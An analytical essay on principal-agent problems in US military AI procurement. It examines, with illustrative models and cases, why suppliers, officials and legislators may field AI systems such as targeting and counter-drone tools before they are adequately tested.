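# Principal-agent problems in defence procurement of AI systems and the pressure to deploy before they are ready

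## Who delegates to whom in military AI procurement, and what counts as deploying too early?

Armed forces and defence ministries seldom buy artificial intelligence as a separate item. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that it usually comes as part of a new platform, an upgrade to an old one, or software that several systems share. A ministry may buy a drone from one company that contains a target-recognition model from a second company, with which the ministry has no contract.

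When a principal delegates a task to an agent, the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal cannot easily check. Economists call the resulting difficulty a principal-agent problem. It can arise between a homeowner and a builder, or between a legislature and a defence ministry. Principals and agents here are always people or organisations, never the AI systems. Military procurement involves a chain of many such relationships. The United States publishes the most about its own chain, so the US chain is the main example.

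### The chain, link by link

Voters are at the top of the chain of delegation. They want to be kept safe at a tolerable price, but they know almost nothing about any particular weapon, partly because of secrecy. A bad system wastes their money and could lose them a war, but they find out about its faults late.

Congress acts for them by writing the law and voting the funds. The Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon systems, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Government Accountability Office's yearly audit for Congress. Legislators want a strong force and want to be re-elected, but a single failed programme rarely decides an election. Much of what they know about a programme comes from the people who run it.

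The defence secretary sets priorities and deadlines for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, told the department in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" force. A secretary wants results within a term of office and sees most programmes only in summary. A failure may damage the secretary politically or surface under a successor.

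The armed services, which rank below the secretary, want capable equipment and secure budgets, and their own people will have to use whatever arrives. Since the reforms of November 2025, much of the power to decide has moved to officials called portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related programmes. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *From DAS to WAS* (2025), they report through their service's acquisition chief to the Pentagon's acquisition chief, but have wide discretion and sole accountability for outcomes. The Air Force named its first five in January 2026 (Edwards, *Air Force Rolls Out Hegseth's Warfighting Acquisition System*, 2026). Under the U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the plan behind the reforms, these executives also directly supervise specialists in contracting, testing and systems engineering. Officials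 whose superiors judge them on delivery will therefore supervise people whose job may be to report that a system is not ready.

The programme office runs a single purchase from day to day and knows more than anyone else in government about its test results and missed targets. Its managers want to deliver on time. A failure can hurt their careers, but they may have moved on before it appears. The Pentagon concedes in the same strategy that it has often not followed its own rules on how long managers stay in post.

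The next link in the chain, outside government, is the main contractor. It wants profit and the next contract, knows the engineering, and stands to lose payments and reputation. An AI subcontractor knows how it trained its model and where the model errs, but may know little about how soldiers will use the model. An April 2026 paper by the advocacy group ARI gives the example of Anthropic's language model Claude, which, according to press reports, is inside the Maven Smart System that the US military uses to find targets.

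Soldiers and civilians bear much of the physical risk but sign none of the contracts. Soldiers at least belong to the organisation buying the system and can pass complaints upwards. Civilians near a foreign battlefield have no vote in the buying country, probably don't know the system exists, and have no agent in the chain of delegation.

The chain of delegation is still changing. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

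### Hidden information and hidden effort

An agent's private knowledge can do harm before a deal or after it, and economists keep the two cases apart because the remedies differ.

Hidden information, or adverse selection, means that the agent knows a relevant fact before the parties agree and the principal does not. Congress addressed one form of it in the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires contractors who negotiate large contracts without adequate price competition to hand over accurate, complete and current cost data, so that the government has the same information as the seller. The U.S. Department of War intends to apply the Act less widely, arguing that more competition will discipline prices. With AI, hidden information about performance is probably more dangerous than hidden information about prices. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which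 would do badly on images of Russia or Germany. The supplier knows which images it used, but a buyer can't learn this from watching a good demonstration over Texas. ARI wants Congress to make suppliers document their training data and known failure modes before any contract award, a requirement roughly equivalent to the Act's but covering performance instead of cost.

Once a contract is in place, the principal cannot observe how much care the agent takes, a problem known as hidden effort or moral hazard. Suppose a supplier has agreed a fixed price for a targeting model and must decide whether to spend two more months looking for rare errors. The supplier would pay for those months itself, and the software would look the same to the buyer either way. Fixed prices became the federal default under an executive order of 30 April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting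 to Commercial Standards*. They give suppliers more reason to economise than contracts that reimburse costs, but they also make suppliers pay for care that the buyer cannot see. The Pentagon's plan to let "mature vendors" certify more of their own work could worsen the problem, because a certificate records that a test took place but may reveal little about how hard the vendor tried to make the system fail.

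### From requirement to fielding

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical procurement cycle into six phases:

1. The ministry assesses what its forces need.
2. It turns the need into technical requirements.
3. It explores the market and invites tenders.
4. It evaluates offers, negotiates and selects a supplier.
5. It manages the contract and the delivery.
6. It reviews the result.

Hidden information causes most of its harm in phase 4, and hidden effort in phase 5. With AI, the phases tend to overlap and repeat. Some suppliers sell AI as a continuously updated service, so the buyer never has a finished product to accept. Goussac and Boulanin describe the resulting dilemma, in which the buyer can either wait until a system meets established safety and security standards or look for new standards that suit AI.

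Most evidence about whether a system works comes from two kinds of test. Developmental tests, usually run by the programme and its supplier, find faults so they can be fixed during development. Operational tests put the system in the hands of ordinary military users in realistic conditions. For a drone that recognises vehicles, a developmental test might check whether the software finds an agreed share of the vehicles in an agreed set of images. The operational test would give the drone to a normal crew in bad weather, with jamming and an opponent who hides his vehicles. A drone can pass one test and fail the other even if nobody cheated. The Pentagon has an independent office to oversee operational testing, and Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports a GAO warning that faster fielding may outpace that oversight.

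Engineers and auditors also use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that rates how far a technology has been demonstrated. GAO describes the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What exists | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Paper studies |
| 2 | An idea for an application | Analysis, perhaps without proof |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Laboratory work on separate elements |
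| 4 | Basic components that work together | Improvised hardware in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components with realistic supporting parts | High-fidelity laboratory integration |
| 6 | A representative prototype | Trials in a simulated operational setting |
| 7 | A prototype near the planned system | Trials in an aircraft, in a vehicle or in space |
| 8 | The finished system | Developmental test against the design specifications |
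| 9 | The finished system, proven on missions | Operational test or actual missions |

The scale does not include a failure rate. It also fits AI poorly, because a demonstration is specific to the version tested and the place where it was tested. If a supplier retrains its model every month, a level 9 rating from last spring is weak evidence about the current version.

### The American routes

Since 2020 the Pentagon has had six acquisition pathways, each with its own reviews and paperwork. DAU's *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways*, the official guide for the buying workforce, says programmes may combine or switch between them.

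The standard route, major capability acquisition, is the slow one. Major programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* describes the later stages of this route. In the development phase, the programme builds and tests the system and verifies that it meets the requirements. Low-rate production and operational testing follow, and officials then decide whether to go to full-rate production.

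Congress created the middle tier pathway in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016, for prototyping or fielding within about five years and with fewer reviews. The Pentagon plans to put at least $49 billion into 23 of the most expensive middle tier programmes. It is also pushing approval down to the lowest permissible level and replacing standing advisory boards with a data system, so that the boards meet only by exception. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies, many of them below technology readiness level 6, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). This does not mean that those 18 programmes deployed too early, since an immature start can just as easily delay a system as lead to premature deployment. GAO's complaint is that middle tier programmes it reviewed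 were ending without anything fit to field.

The software pathway suits code that changes constantly, because users and developers agree on broad needs and the programme delivers in small releases. In March 2025 Hegseth made it the preferred route for all software in weapon systems and made "other transactions" the default form of award on it. An other transaction agreement is a type of contract that programmes can also use on other pathways. Most of the usual federal purchasing rules don't apply to it, which helps companies that have never sold to the military start work on a prototype quickly. A production deal can follow.

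### When is early too early?

None of these shortcuts is wrong in itself. Premature deployment means fielding a system (handing it to military units for operational use) earlier than a fully informed principal would choose after weighing all the losses that failure and delay could cause. A fully informed principal knows the odds but not the outcome, so neither a failure in the field nor a lucky success proves whether the system was fielded too early.

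Some invented numbers help. Suppose six more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 10 to 4 per cent, and such a failure would kill 50 people. The testing saves three lives in expectation (0.06 × 50). If enemy drones would meanwhile kill five people whom the system could have protected, the informed principal fields it now, faults and all. If waiting costs only one life, the principal waits. In general, waiting is right when

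ΔP × L > D

where ΔP is the fall in the probability of failure, L the loss from a failure and D the cost of delay.

An agent makes the same comparison with different weights. Suppose an official feels a tenth of the loss from failure and half of the loss from delay. If waiting would lose one life, the official weighs 0.3 for failure against 0.5 for delay and fields the system, although the principal would have waited. An official who is blamed for every accident but never for lateness might have the opposite weights. If waiting would lose five lives, that official weighs 1.5 for failure against 0.5 for delay and keeps testing, although the principal would have fielded the system. Agents can therefore err in either direction, and the U.S. Department of War believes that they have mostly been too cautious. The strategy discusses "entrenched risk-averse behaviors" and proposes bonuses for managers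 who take risks that succeed.

Counter-drone defence lends some support to the department's view. A former head of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force writes in The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon Built a Faster Engine, Nobody Built the Steering* that American soldiers fire $400,000 Stinger missiles at drones worth a few hundred dollars because cheap interceptors already proven in Ukraine have no fast path into US units. An imperfect interceptor this month may well be more useful than a polished one next year. He also complains that nobody measures whether fielded systems work against an enemy who keeps adapting. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a system was deployed too early.

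Deciding what to include in "all the costs" is also a moral choice. The definition used here includes the deaths of foreign civilians. An electorate that counted only its own dead might rationally field a system that it would hold back if it counted those deaths too.

### Ready for what?

The probability of failure depends on the job, and "military AI" covers at least three quite different ones.

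An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis have been able to do this for decades, but they follow fixed rules that engineers can trace. Newer machine-learning systems get their behaviour from training, and it becomes hard to predict in unfamiliar conditions. An autonomous weapon is ready when its errors are rare enough in the places where a commander will use it, because there may be no one able to catch them. US policy (Directive 3000.09) requires realistic testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons.

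AI that recommends targets leaves the decision with a person. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, began by picking out objects of interest in drone footage for human analysts. Readiness here depends on both the software and the analyst. Even a fairly accurate model can be unready if analysts have no time to question it, or if they fall into automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, which suggests how small the difference between recommending and deciding can become.

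Readiness is hardest to judge for general-purpose language models such as Claude. One model can summarise reports, write code and answer questions about a target list. No single specification covers all these tasks, so a buyer can only judge the model ready for a specific use. Good performance at summarising intelligence reports is poor evidence that the same model should rank targets. When Claude runs inside Maven, as it reportedly did during the 2026 operations against Iran, the model and the analysts who rely on it need testing in that role.

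## Why would a supplier offer a system before it is ready?

A company that develops a weapon for the US military expects its largest profits when the government buys the weapon in quantity. It must first win a competition, which the government usually decides while much of the system has yet to be built. The supplier therefore has reasons to make promises early and sometimes to deliver a system that it knows needs more work.

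### The prize comes after the design

Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argued that governments reward good weapon designs by letting the winning firm earn more than the normal return on capital when it produces them. He called this extra profit ("economic profit" or "rent") a prize, and he thought regulators have to organise defence procurement this way.

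Rogerson used stock prices to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found that they were large. Suppose two firms have equal chances of winning a contract that will bring $1 billion in economic profit. Investors should already have added $500 million to the value of each firm. When the government announces its choice, the winner's value rises by $500 million and the loser's falls by the same amount, so the two movements together equal the prize.

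These profits survive government audits because the government learns about cost savings late, according to Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2011) in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems*, a study for the Pentagon. The government negotiates a fixed price for each year's batch, using the costs it knows at the time. The contractor then finds cheaper ways to build the weapon and keeps the savings. By the time the government sees the lower costs, it has already priced the next batch or two at the old level. For example, it agreed the first full-rate contract for the F-22 fighter in 2004 but did not know the true cost of those aircraft until about 2007 or 2008. The study credits Rogerson (1994), in *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, with the first analytical account of this lag.

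The prize encourages suppliers to be careful as well as to hurry. The government pays it out batch by batch, can cut later orders, and usually keeps the early batches small until operational testing is complete. A firm that expects the tests to reveal a fault has good reason to fix it beforehand.

But waiting costs the firm money. At an illustrative discount rate of 10 per cent, $1 billion a year from now is worth about $909 million today. Suppose the firm has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the prize if it goes ahead now. A year's delay then pays only if the extra work raises that chance above 88 per cent (0.8 × 1.1). If the buyer's tests would miss the fault anyway, the extra work hardly changes the chance, so the firm goes ahead. The supplier's decision therefore depends heavily on how well the buyer can test.

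Official profit rules have handled this incentive awkwardly. In *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy*, Rogerson (1992) noted that the Pentagon's regulations did not explicitly treat economic profit as a payment for innovation, which he considered the most important kind of incentive payment. Congress later asked the Pentagon to use profit more to stimulate innovation, and GAO cautioned in *Contract Management* (2001) that such a policy might not reinforce the Pentagon's emphasis on mature technology.

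Later theory suggests that follow-on work is nonetheless a sensible reward. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) study a buyer who cannot verify how hard a firm worked on an idea and does not know what it would cost the firm to carry it out. The buyer does best by rewarding the innovator mainly with a follow-on contract, adding a cash prize only for very valuable ideas. But if the idea is worth less than a certain threshold, the buyer should put the innovator at a disadvantage in the competition for that contract. A ministry that can't tell a reliable targeting model from an unreliable one will struggle to apply the threshold, and may favour whichever firm offered a model first.

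### Bidding low and promising early

Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer described a related practice in *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), a classic economic study of American weapons buying. Firms bid low to win a programme and expect to recover the money once the government depends on them, which the trade calls "buying in". After the government has chosen one design and dropped the others, replacing the winner would take years, so the winner can negotiate from a strong position.

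The same reasoning applies to delivery dates and performance, even if nobody lies. Suppose a system will take five years to build, and five teams honestly estimate the time at anywhere from three years to seven. A buyer who prefers early delivery will choose the team that said three, and that team will then have a deadline it can't meet.

Some evidence suggests that competition produces promises of this kind. Dominy and colleagues report that development costs usually grow well beyond the official baseline, partly because the first estimates were unrealistic and partly because the Pentagon changes what it wants. They suggest that competition with a Navy missile may have encouraged the ambitious price goals for JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile. JASSM's average unit price then almost doubled.

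The problem seems to be worse for satellites. The government often buys only a few of each type, under a single contract that covers both development and construction. Bidders tended to propose radical innovations and schedules that proved unachievable. Dominy and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since a satellite builder has no long run of later orders to lose. That is plausible, but satellites are also difficult to build, and a few case studies can't separate the two explanations.

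A supplier that makes a promise it cannot keep may simply deliver the system late. But missing a deadline also gives the supplier a reason to present whatever it has as good enough, particularly when the buyer cannot easily see the remaining faults.

### Dividing effort between speed and reliability

Suppliers also have to decide how to use their engineers. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). When an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure some better than others, a strong reward for one task can draw effort away from the rest.

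Suppose a supplier divides its effort between speed, *s*, and reliability, *r*. The effort costs it

s²/2 + r²/2 + k·s·r

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number *k* measures how much work on one task affects the cost of work on the other. If *k* is positive, working on speed makes work on reliability more expensive, perhaps because the same engineers do both. The buyer pays at rate *b* for speed and *d* for reliability.

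The supplier adds effort to each task until the extra reward equals the extra cost:

b = s + k·r  
d = r + k·s

Solving the two equations gives

s = (b − k·d)/(1 − k²)  
r = (d − k·b)/(1 − k²)

With k = 0.5 and both rewards at 1, the supplier puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If the buyer halves only the reward for reliability, reliability effort drops to zero and speed effort rises to 1. The supplier shifts its effort because speed is now a better use of its time, even though the buyer has not asked for less reliability.

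| Case (illustrative numbers) | k | b | d | Speed effort | Reliability effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weaker reward for reliability | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Somewhat weaker reward for speed as well | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Both rewards halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weaker reward for reliability, but the tasks help each other | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

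Reliability effort falls to zero whenever *d* is no larger than *k·b*, as is the case with these numbers. Real suppliers always do some testing, but in the model reliability effort falls for any positive *k*.

A buyer might reward reliability weakly even if it cares about reliability a great deal, because reliability is hard to measure. A delivery date is easy to check, but a targeting model's true failure rate might become clear only in a war, years after the last payment. Until then, the buyer has to rely on an imperfect test, and luck can give a careless firm a better score than a careful one. If payment depends on that score, a firm that dislikes risk will ask for a higher price, so the buyer has reason to tie less of the payment to the score.

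Holmström and Milgrom's framework puts a size on this effect. Suppose that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the buyer and that the buyer observes speed perfectly. Let *σ²* be the variance of the error in measuring reliability and *ρ* the supplier's aversion to risk. The best rates for the buyer are then

d = 1/(1 + ρσ²)  
b = 1 − k·ρσ²·d

If ρσ² = 1 and k = 0.5, the buyer should set *d* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.75, which is the third case in the table. So a buyer that can't measure reliability well should also pay less for speed. If it keeps the full reward for speed, the supplier will put no effort into reliability.

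The Pentagon often rewards suppliers for speed. ARI's *The New Iron Triangle* points out that the department paid hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives to accelerate F-35 deliveries. In 2024 the aircraft were still an average of 238 days late.

ARI argues that the Pentagon is now sacrificing reliability for speed and capability in military AI. It thinks this trade-off is unnecessary, because early testing prevents expensive rework. Its example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers, security specialists and IT operators in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. In the model, this amounts to claiming that *k* is negative, meaning that the tasks help each other. A weak reward for reliability then does much less damage, as the last row of the table shows.

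The sign of *k* probably depends on the stage of testing. Finding an ordinary bug in the first week saves time later. Searching for a rare error that a vehicle-recognition model makes when vehicles are in snow or under camouflage takes weeks that the supplier could have spent on delivery. Kessel Run is good evidence about ordinary software faults, but weaker evidence about the last and most time-consuming part of testing a machine-learning system.

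### Start-ups and AI laboratories

Established contractors can often cover the cost of a delay with income from their other programmes, but a start-up funded by venture capital may run out of money before its system is ready.

Suppose a start-up has cash for eighteen months and a drone-guidance system that needs two years of work. If it bids now, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning a contract that would make the company worth $1 billion, followed by a 30 per cent chance that the system fails badly and leaves the company worthless. Bidding now is therefore worth $350 million on average (0.5 × 0.7 × $1 billion). If it waits, the system will work, but the company has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving long enough to win the contract. Waiting is therefore worth $200 million on average, so the owners will prefer to bid now. This calculation does not include the lives of soldiers who might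 die because of a fault, and if that happens the owners can lose no more than their investment.

The numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence of how large this pressure is. Rogerson could infer the value of a contract from daily share prices, but private companies have none, and their valuations change mainly when they raise money. A small contract can suggest that larger ones will follow. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary of research on the US Air Force, explains that firms see government research contracts as an implicit promise of future demand. Investors who take the same view would value a first contract at much more than the payment it brings.

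This makes a public demonstration valuable too. A founder can show investors and officials a drone finding its target, but a low failure rate is harder to show. Yet a system that fails one time in five will pass a single demonstration 80 per cent of the time, and three in a row about half the time, even if the supplier does not choose the weather or rehearse the route.

Many newer firms develop products with their own money and then look for a military buyer. This can help, because the firm doesn't have to promise an invention to win a development contract, and the buyer can try the product before paying for it. But the firm also pays for every extra month of testing. A wealthy company with patient investors may be able to test for longer than a government programme would, but a company that needs to raise money soon probably can't.

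The large AI laboratories are less obviously at risk of running out of cash before a particular military deadline. ARI puts the Pentagon's contracts with leading laboratories at nearly $200 million each for a year of service, covering models that could serve thousands of uses. Each laboratory may care more about becoming the established supplier than about the payment. Once analysts have learned to work with one company's model, and engineers have connected it to classified data and other software, replacing it becomes expensive. A laboratory that waits until its model is more reliable may find that a competitor's model is already part of the system.

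A supplier can benefit greatly from arriving first. Harris, an established radio manufacturer, was on the losing side of a 2005 competition for part of the Joint Tactical Radio System. According to Dominy and colleagues, it kept developing its own radio with its own money and rushed it to market when the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created urgent demand. The Harris radio could not do everything the official one was supposed to do, but soldiers could have it immediately. The Army and Marines bought it in large numbers, which threatened the official programme. The radio may well have been ready for the functions it had, so this was not necessarily premature deployment.

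### Lobbying for faster procurement

Suppliers also try to change the rules under which they compete. Goussac and Boulanin describe how AI and defence companies have repeated and amplified governments' arguments about urgency. OpenAI has stressed that the United States needs to stay ahead of China. Other firms present AI as the answer to having far more sensor data than human analysts can read.

Newer defence companies have been especially active. In 2024 the data-analysis company Palantir and the autonomous-weapons maker Anduril started a consortium to challenge the established contractors. Their representatives also told a British parliamentary inquiry that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. In 2025 the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry organisation, called for shifting attention from innovation to deploying existing capabilities, which would benefit companies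 that already have a product to sell.

The companies' complaint may be valid even though it serves their interests. Goussac and Boulanin note that people well beyond industry have long agreed that military procurement is too bureaucratic. This agreement also makes the influence of lobbying hard to measure, because officials who already want faster procurement might have made the reforms companies asked for without being lobbied.

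Most of these companies ask for shorter paperwork, quicker decisions and more commercial purchasing, rather than openly asking for less testing. In the several-tasks model, however, a higher reward for speed can reduce effort on reliability even when the reward for reliability stays the same. With *d* at 0.5, raising the reward for speed from 0.5 to 1 cuts reliability effort from 0.33 to zero. Faster buying is therefore safer if the buyer gets better at measuring reliability at the same time.

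Governments may find it difficult to check suppliers, because much of the expertise belongs to those firms. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that states want both competent private experts and control over them, but more control tends to reduce the benefits of the experts' independence. When private technology is changing fast, they expect governments to prefer voluntary guidelines with weak monitoring. They do not expect governments to stay permissive for ever, since strong military rivalry also gives states a reason to take back control.

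### What might make a supplier wait?

Of the reasons a supplier might wait until a system is ready, the prospect of repeat business has the best evidence behind it. In the early 1980s the Air Force was unhappy with the reliability of the Pratt & Whitney engine in its F-15 and F-16 fighters and brought in General Electric as a competitor. Dominy and colleagues report that the Air Force then obtained more reliable engines and better warranties from both companies. It was able to reward reliability directly because the aircraft flew every day in peacetime and mechanics could count the faults. A buyer would have far fewer chances to measure the reliability of a model that selects targets only in wartime.

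The C-17 transport aircraft is another encouraging case. In December 1993, after years of poor performance, delays and cost overruns, the Pentagon put the programme on two years' probation and left the purchase of the remaining 80 aircraft in doubt. Boeing offered a version of its 747 freighter as an alternative. The C-17 programme improved enough for the Pentagon to approve the 80 aircraft, and the last 100 of the planned 120 cost $21.8 billion, compared with an independent estimate of $26.3 billion. The threat not to buy more C-17s was credible because the alternative was based on an existing aircraft.

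*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) concludes that the incentive is only as strong as the government's ability to put later profits at risk. A ministry with several similar language models to choose from can threaten to switch, but the threat is much weaker if it has built one model deeply into its targeting software. The threat is also weak in the traditional arms industry, because large competitions have become rare. In the nine years after Boeing lost the F-35 competition in 2001, the Pentagon awarded no other fighter development contract.

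A supplier's wider reputation may also make it careful. The 2011 study lists reputation and the wish to do well on a project that matters to national security as incentives for good work, but it does not measure either. Reputation works best when customers hear about failures and know whom to blame. Secrecy limits what other buyers hear, and blame is harder to assign when a military system contains software from several companies. For an AI laboratory with many civilian customers, a public disaster might cost more than the military contract was worth. That should encourage caution, although the laboratory might expect the details of a failure to remain classified.

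Firms sometimes risk a lot of their own money to win a contract. Seven teams reportedly spent about $100 million each on their proposals in the competition that produced the F-22. Northrop, which lost the final round, wrote off $73 million in 1989 and $66 million in 1990. It lost that money because it did not win the contract, not because an aircraft it designed had failed in service. Such investment gives a firm a strong reason to make an attractive offer but only an indirect reason to make a reliable product. Firms also recover some of the spending that is apparently private. Two shipyards sharply increased their research and bidding expenses before a destroyer competition, and seem to have recovered the costs through the overheads they charged the government.

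Employees can refuse to help or threaten to leave, and companies have practical reasons to listen because skilled AI engineers are hard to replace. In the best-known example, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work on Project Maven after thousands of employees protested. But those employees objected mainly to working on warfare at all, and their protest removed one supplier without making the others test for longer. When Anthropic resisted loosening the limits in its Pentagon contract, the dispute was also about permitted uses as well as reliability. An engineer who thinks a model needs two more months of testing has a less dramatic complaint, which outsiders will rarely hear about.

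## Why would officials and legislators accept an unready system?

A supplier can offer an unready system, but officials must accept it and legislators must fund it. Officials and legislators are also agents who act for soldiers, taxpayers and voters, but they have their own careers, budgets and elections to consider.

### Blame for malfunction and blame for delay

An Army official might have to decide whether to field a new system for shooting down drones now or test it for another six months. In this invented example, waiting would prevent 20 deaths from malfunctions but lead to 12 others, because units would keep using an older, less effective method. A fully informed principal would wait, since that would save eight lives on balance.

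The official expects to take full blame for deaths from delay but only half the blame for deaths from malfunction. She therefore counts 10 deaths against fielding the system now and 12 against waiting, so she fields it now. She may know everything the principal would want to know and care a great deal about the soldiers, but she would still expect more blame for waiting.

More generally, she fields the system now whenever

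m × 20 < d × 12

where *m* is her share of the blame for malfunction and *d* her share of the blame for delay. With these death tolls, she fields too early if *m* is less than 60 per cent of *d*. Her superiors can correct the decision by raising *m* or by lowering *d*. Making her "more accountable" in general won't help if it raises both in proportion.

### Postings, promotions and later jobs

An official's share of the blame for a malfunction depends partly on whether she is still in the job when it happens. A missed delivery date is visible at once, but a hidden fault may take years to appear. A leaked Pentagon memo reported by the Washington Times (2025) described the usual postings of two or three years as too short to finish a project. Suppose a fielded system has a 20 per cent chance each year of revealing a serious hidden fault. The chance that the fault appears while the official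 is in charge is 20 per cent if she leaves after one year and 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴) if she stays for four.

Promotion may add to the pressure. Launching a programme or delivering its first units gives an officer an achievement to show a promotion board, while six more months of testing gives them little. Someone who launched a programme also has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favourably. This account is plausible, but its importance is hard to measure because American promotion boards deliberate in secret.

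The Pentagon's November 2025 reforms lengthen some postings. Portfolio acquisition executives will serve four-year terms with a possible two-year extension, according to Carahsoft's *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025), a vendor's summary of the new rules. Schwartz (2026), an acquisition specialist, notes that the Pentagon has tried longer tenures for programme managers before. The law firm Steptoe says the executives' pay will depend partly on delivering on time. In the drone-defence example, the longer term and the bonus have opposite effects.

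| Case (illustrative numbers) | Weight on malfunction | Weight on delay | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed principal | 1 | 1 | 20 against 12 | Wait |
| Official in a short posting | 0.5 | 1 | 10 against 12 | Field now |
| Official in a longer posting | 0.8 | 1 | 16 against 12 | Wait |
| Longer posting plus a bonus for on-time delivery | 0.8 | 1.5 | 16 against 18 | Field now |

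If a smaller bonus raised the weight on delay to 1.3 or less, the official would still wait. So the size of the bonus matters, and so does whether an executive can lose it if a system later fails.

Officials who hope to work for a supplier after leaving government also have a reason not to annoy it by rejecting its product. US law generally stops officials who managed a large contract from taking pay from that contractor for a year. This makes a direct exchange of favours harder, but an official can wait a year or join a different firm in the same industry. The hope of a later job could also encourage rigour, since companies may want to hire someone with a reputation for technical judgement.

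People move from industry into government as well. In September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of the future of warfare led by Elon Musk of SpaceX, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, they are to identify critical gaps in military capability and propose solutions by 28 January 2027. Luckey knows far more than most officials about building autonomous weapons, but he would also profit if the study identified a gap that Anduril's products could fill.

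### Money that expires

Congress usually attaches an expiry date to the money it provides. The Pentagon's operations and maintenance funds normally last one year, research funds two and most procurement funds three. An office that has not committed its money by the deadline loses it, and may get less the next year because legislators conclude it asked for too much.

A sensible manager keeps some money in reserve for emergencies. If none comes, she has to spend the reserve in the last few weeks of the year, and she may approve projects she would have rejected in the spring.

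Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this idea on procurement spending by the whole US federal government. They first found that spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The last week therefore accounts for about 9 per cent of the year's spending, compared with 2 per cent if spending were even.

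Liebman and Mahoney also looked at the quality ratings of information technology projects, because a year-end spending rush alone would not prove waste. An office might have good reasons to postpone useful purchases until it was sure it could afford them. The year-end projects had substantially lower ratings, which suggests that officials accept worse projects when their money is about to expire. They also analyse what agencies would gain from being allowed to carry unused funds into the next year.

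This is the best statistical evidence that a budget rule can lower officials' standards, but it does not directly measure premature deployment. The data cover civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, and a poorly rated project is not necessarily dangerous. An office can also meet the deadline by signing a contract in September, then test the product for as long as it likes. The effect on fielding is probably strongest for AI that the Pentagon buys as a yearly service, since the supplier can switch it on soon after the contract starts. It is probably weaker for a new drone developed over several years with funds that take longer to expire.

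### Votes and local jobs

Legislators can claim credit for a programme on the day they fund it. A failure may come years later, and they can blame the Pentagon or the supplier. They also represent particular places. If a production line employs 2,000 people in one congressional district, that district's representative will hear about any pause from the workers, their families and the local newspaper. The soldiers a malfunction might kill come from all over the country, and nobody knows beforehand who they are.

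Concern for local jobs can delay AI as well as hurry it. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, the services have to keep funding systems they do not want, and legislators often defend these systems because of the jobs that depend on them. Money that protects an old aircraft is then unavailable for its autonomous replacement. The danger of premature deployment is greater once a factory for the new system has opened, because pausing production after a bad test result would then eliminate jobs too.

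This matters more for drones than for language models, whose developers work in a few cities and need no assembly line in Ohio or Alabama. Military bases bring local benefits like those of factories. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reported that in the September 2026 speech, Hegseth announced a new base for 15,000 to 20,000 troops and invited state governors to make their "best sales pitch" for it. The governors will be competing for the jobs, although a base does not have to pass an operational test.

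### Several principals with different demands

A programme manager works for a portfolio acquisition executive, but also has to satisfy a military service, the defence secretary, the White House and several committees of Congress. When these principals want different things, she has good reason to serve whoever checks her work most often and can do most for her career.

A presidential memorandum on AI, signed in June 2026, could encourage haste. It called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for "assurance", meaning work to make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that the memorandum did not name an office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it. An official who deploys a model late will have to explain the delay to a superior, but perhaps nobody will question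 her if she neglects assurance.

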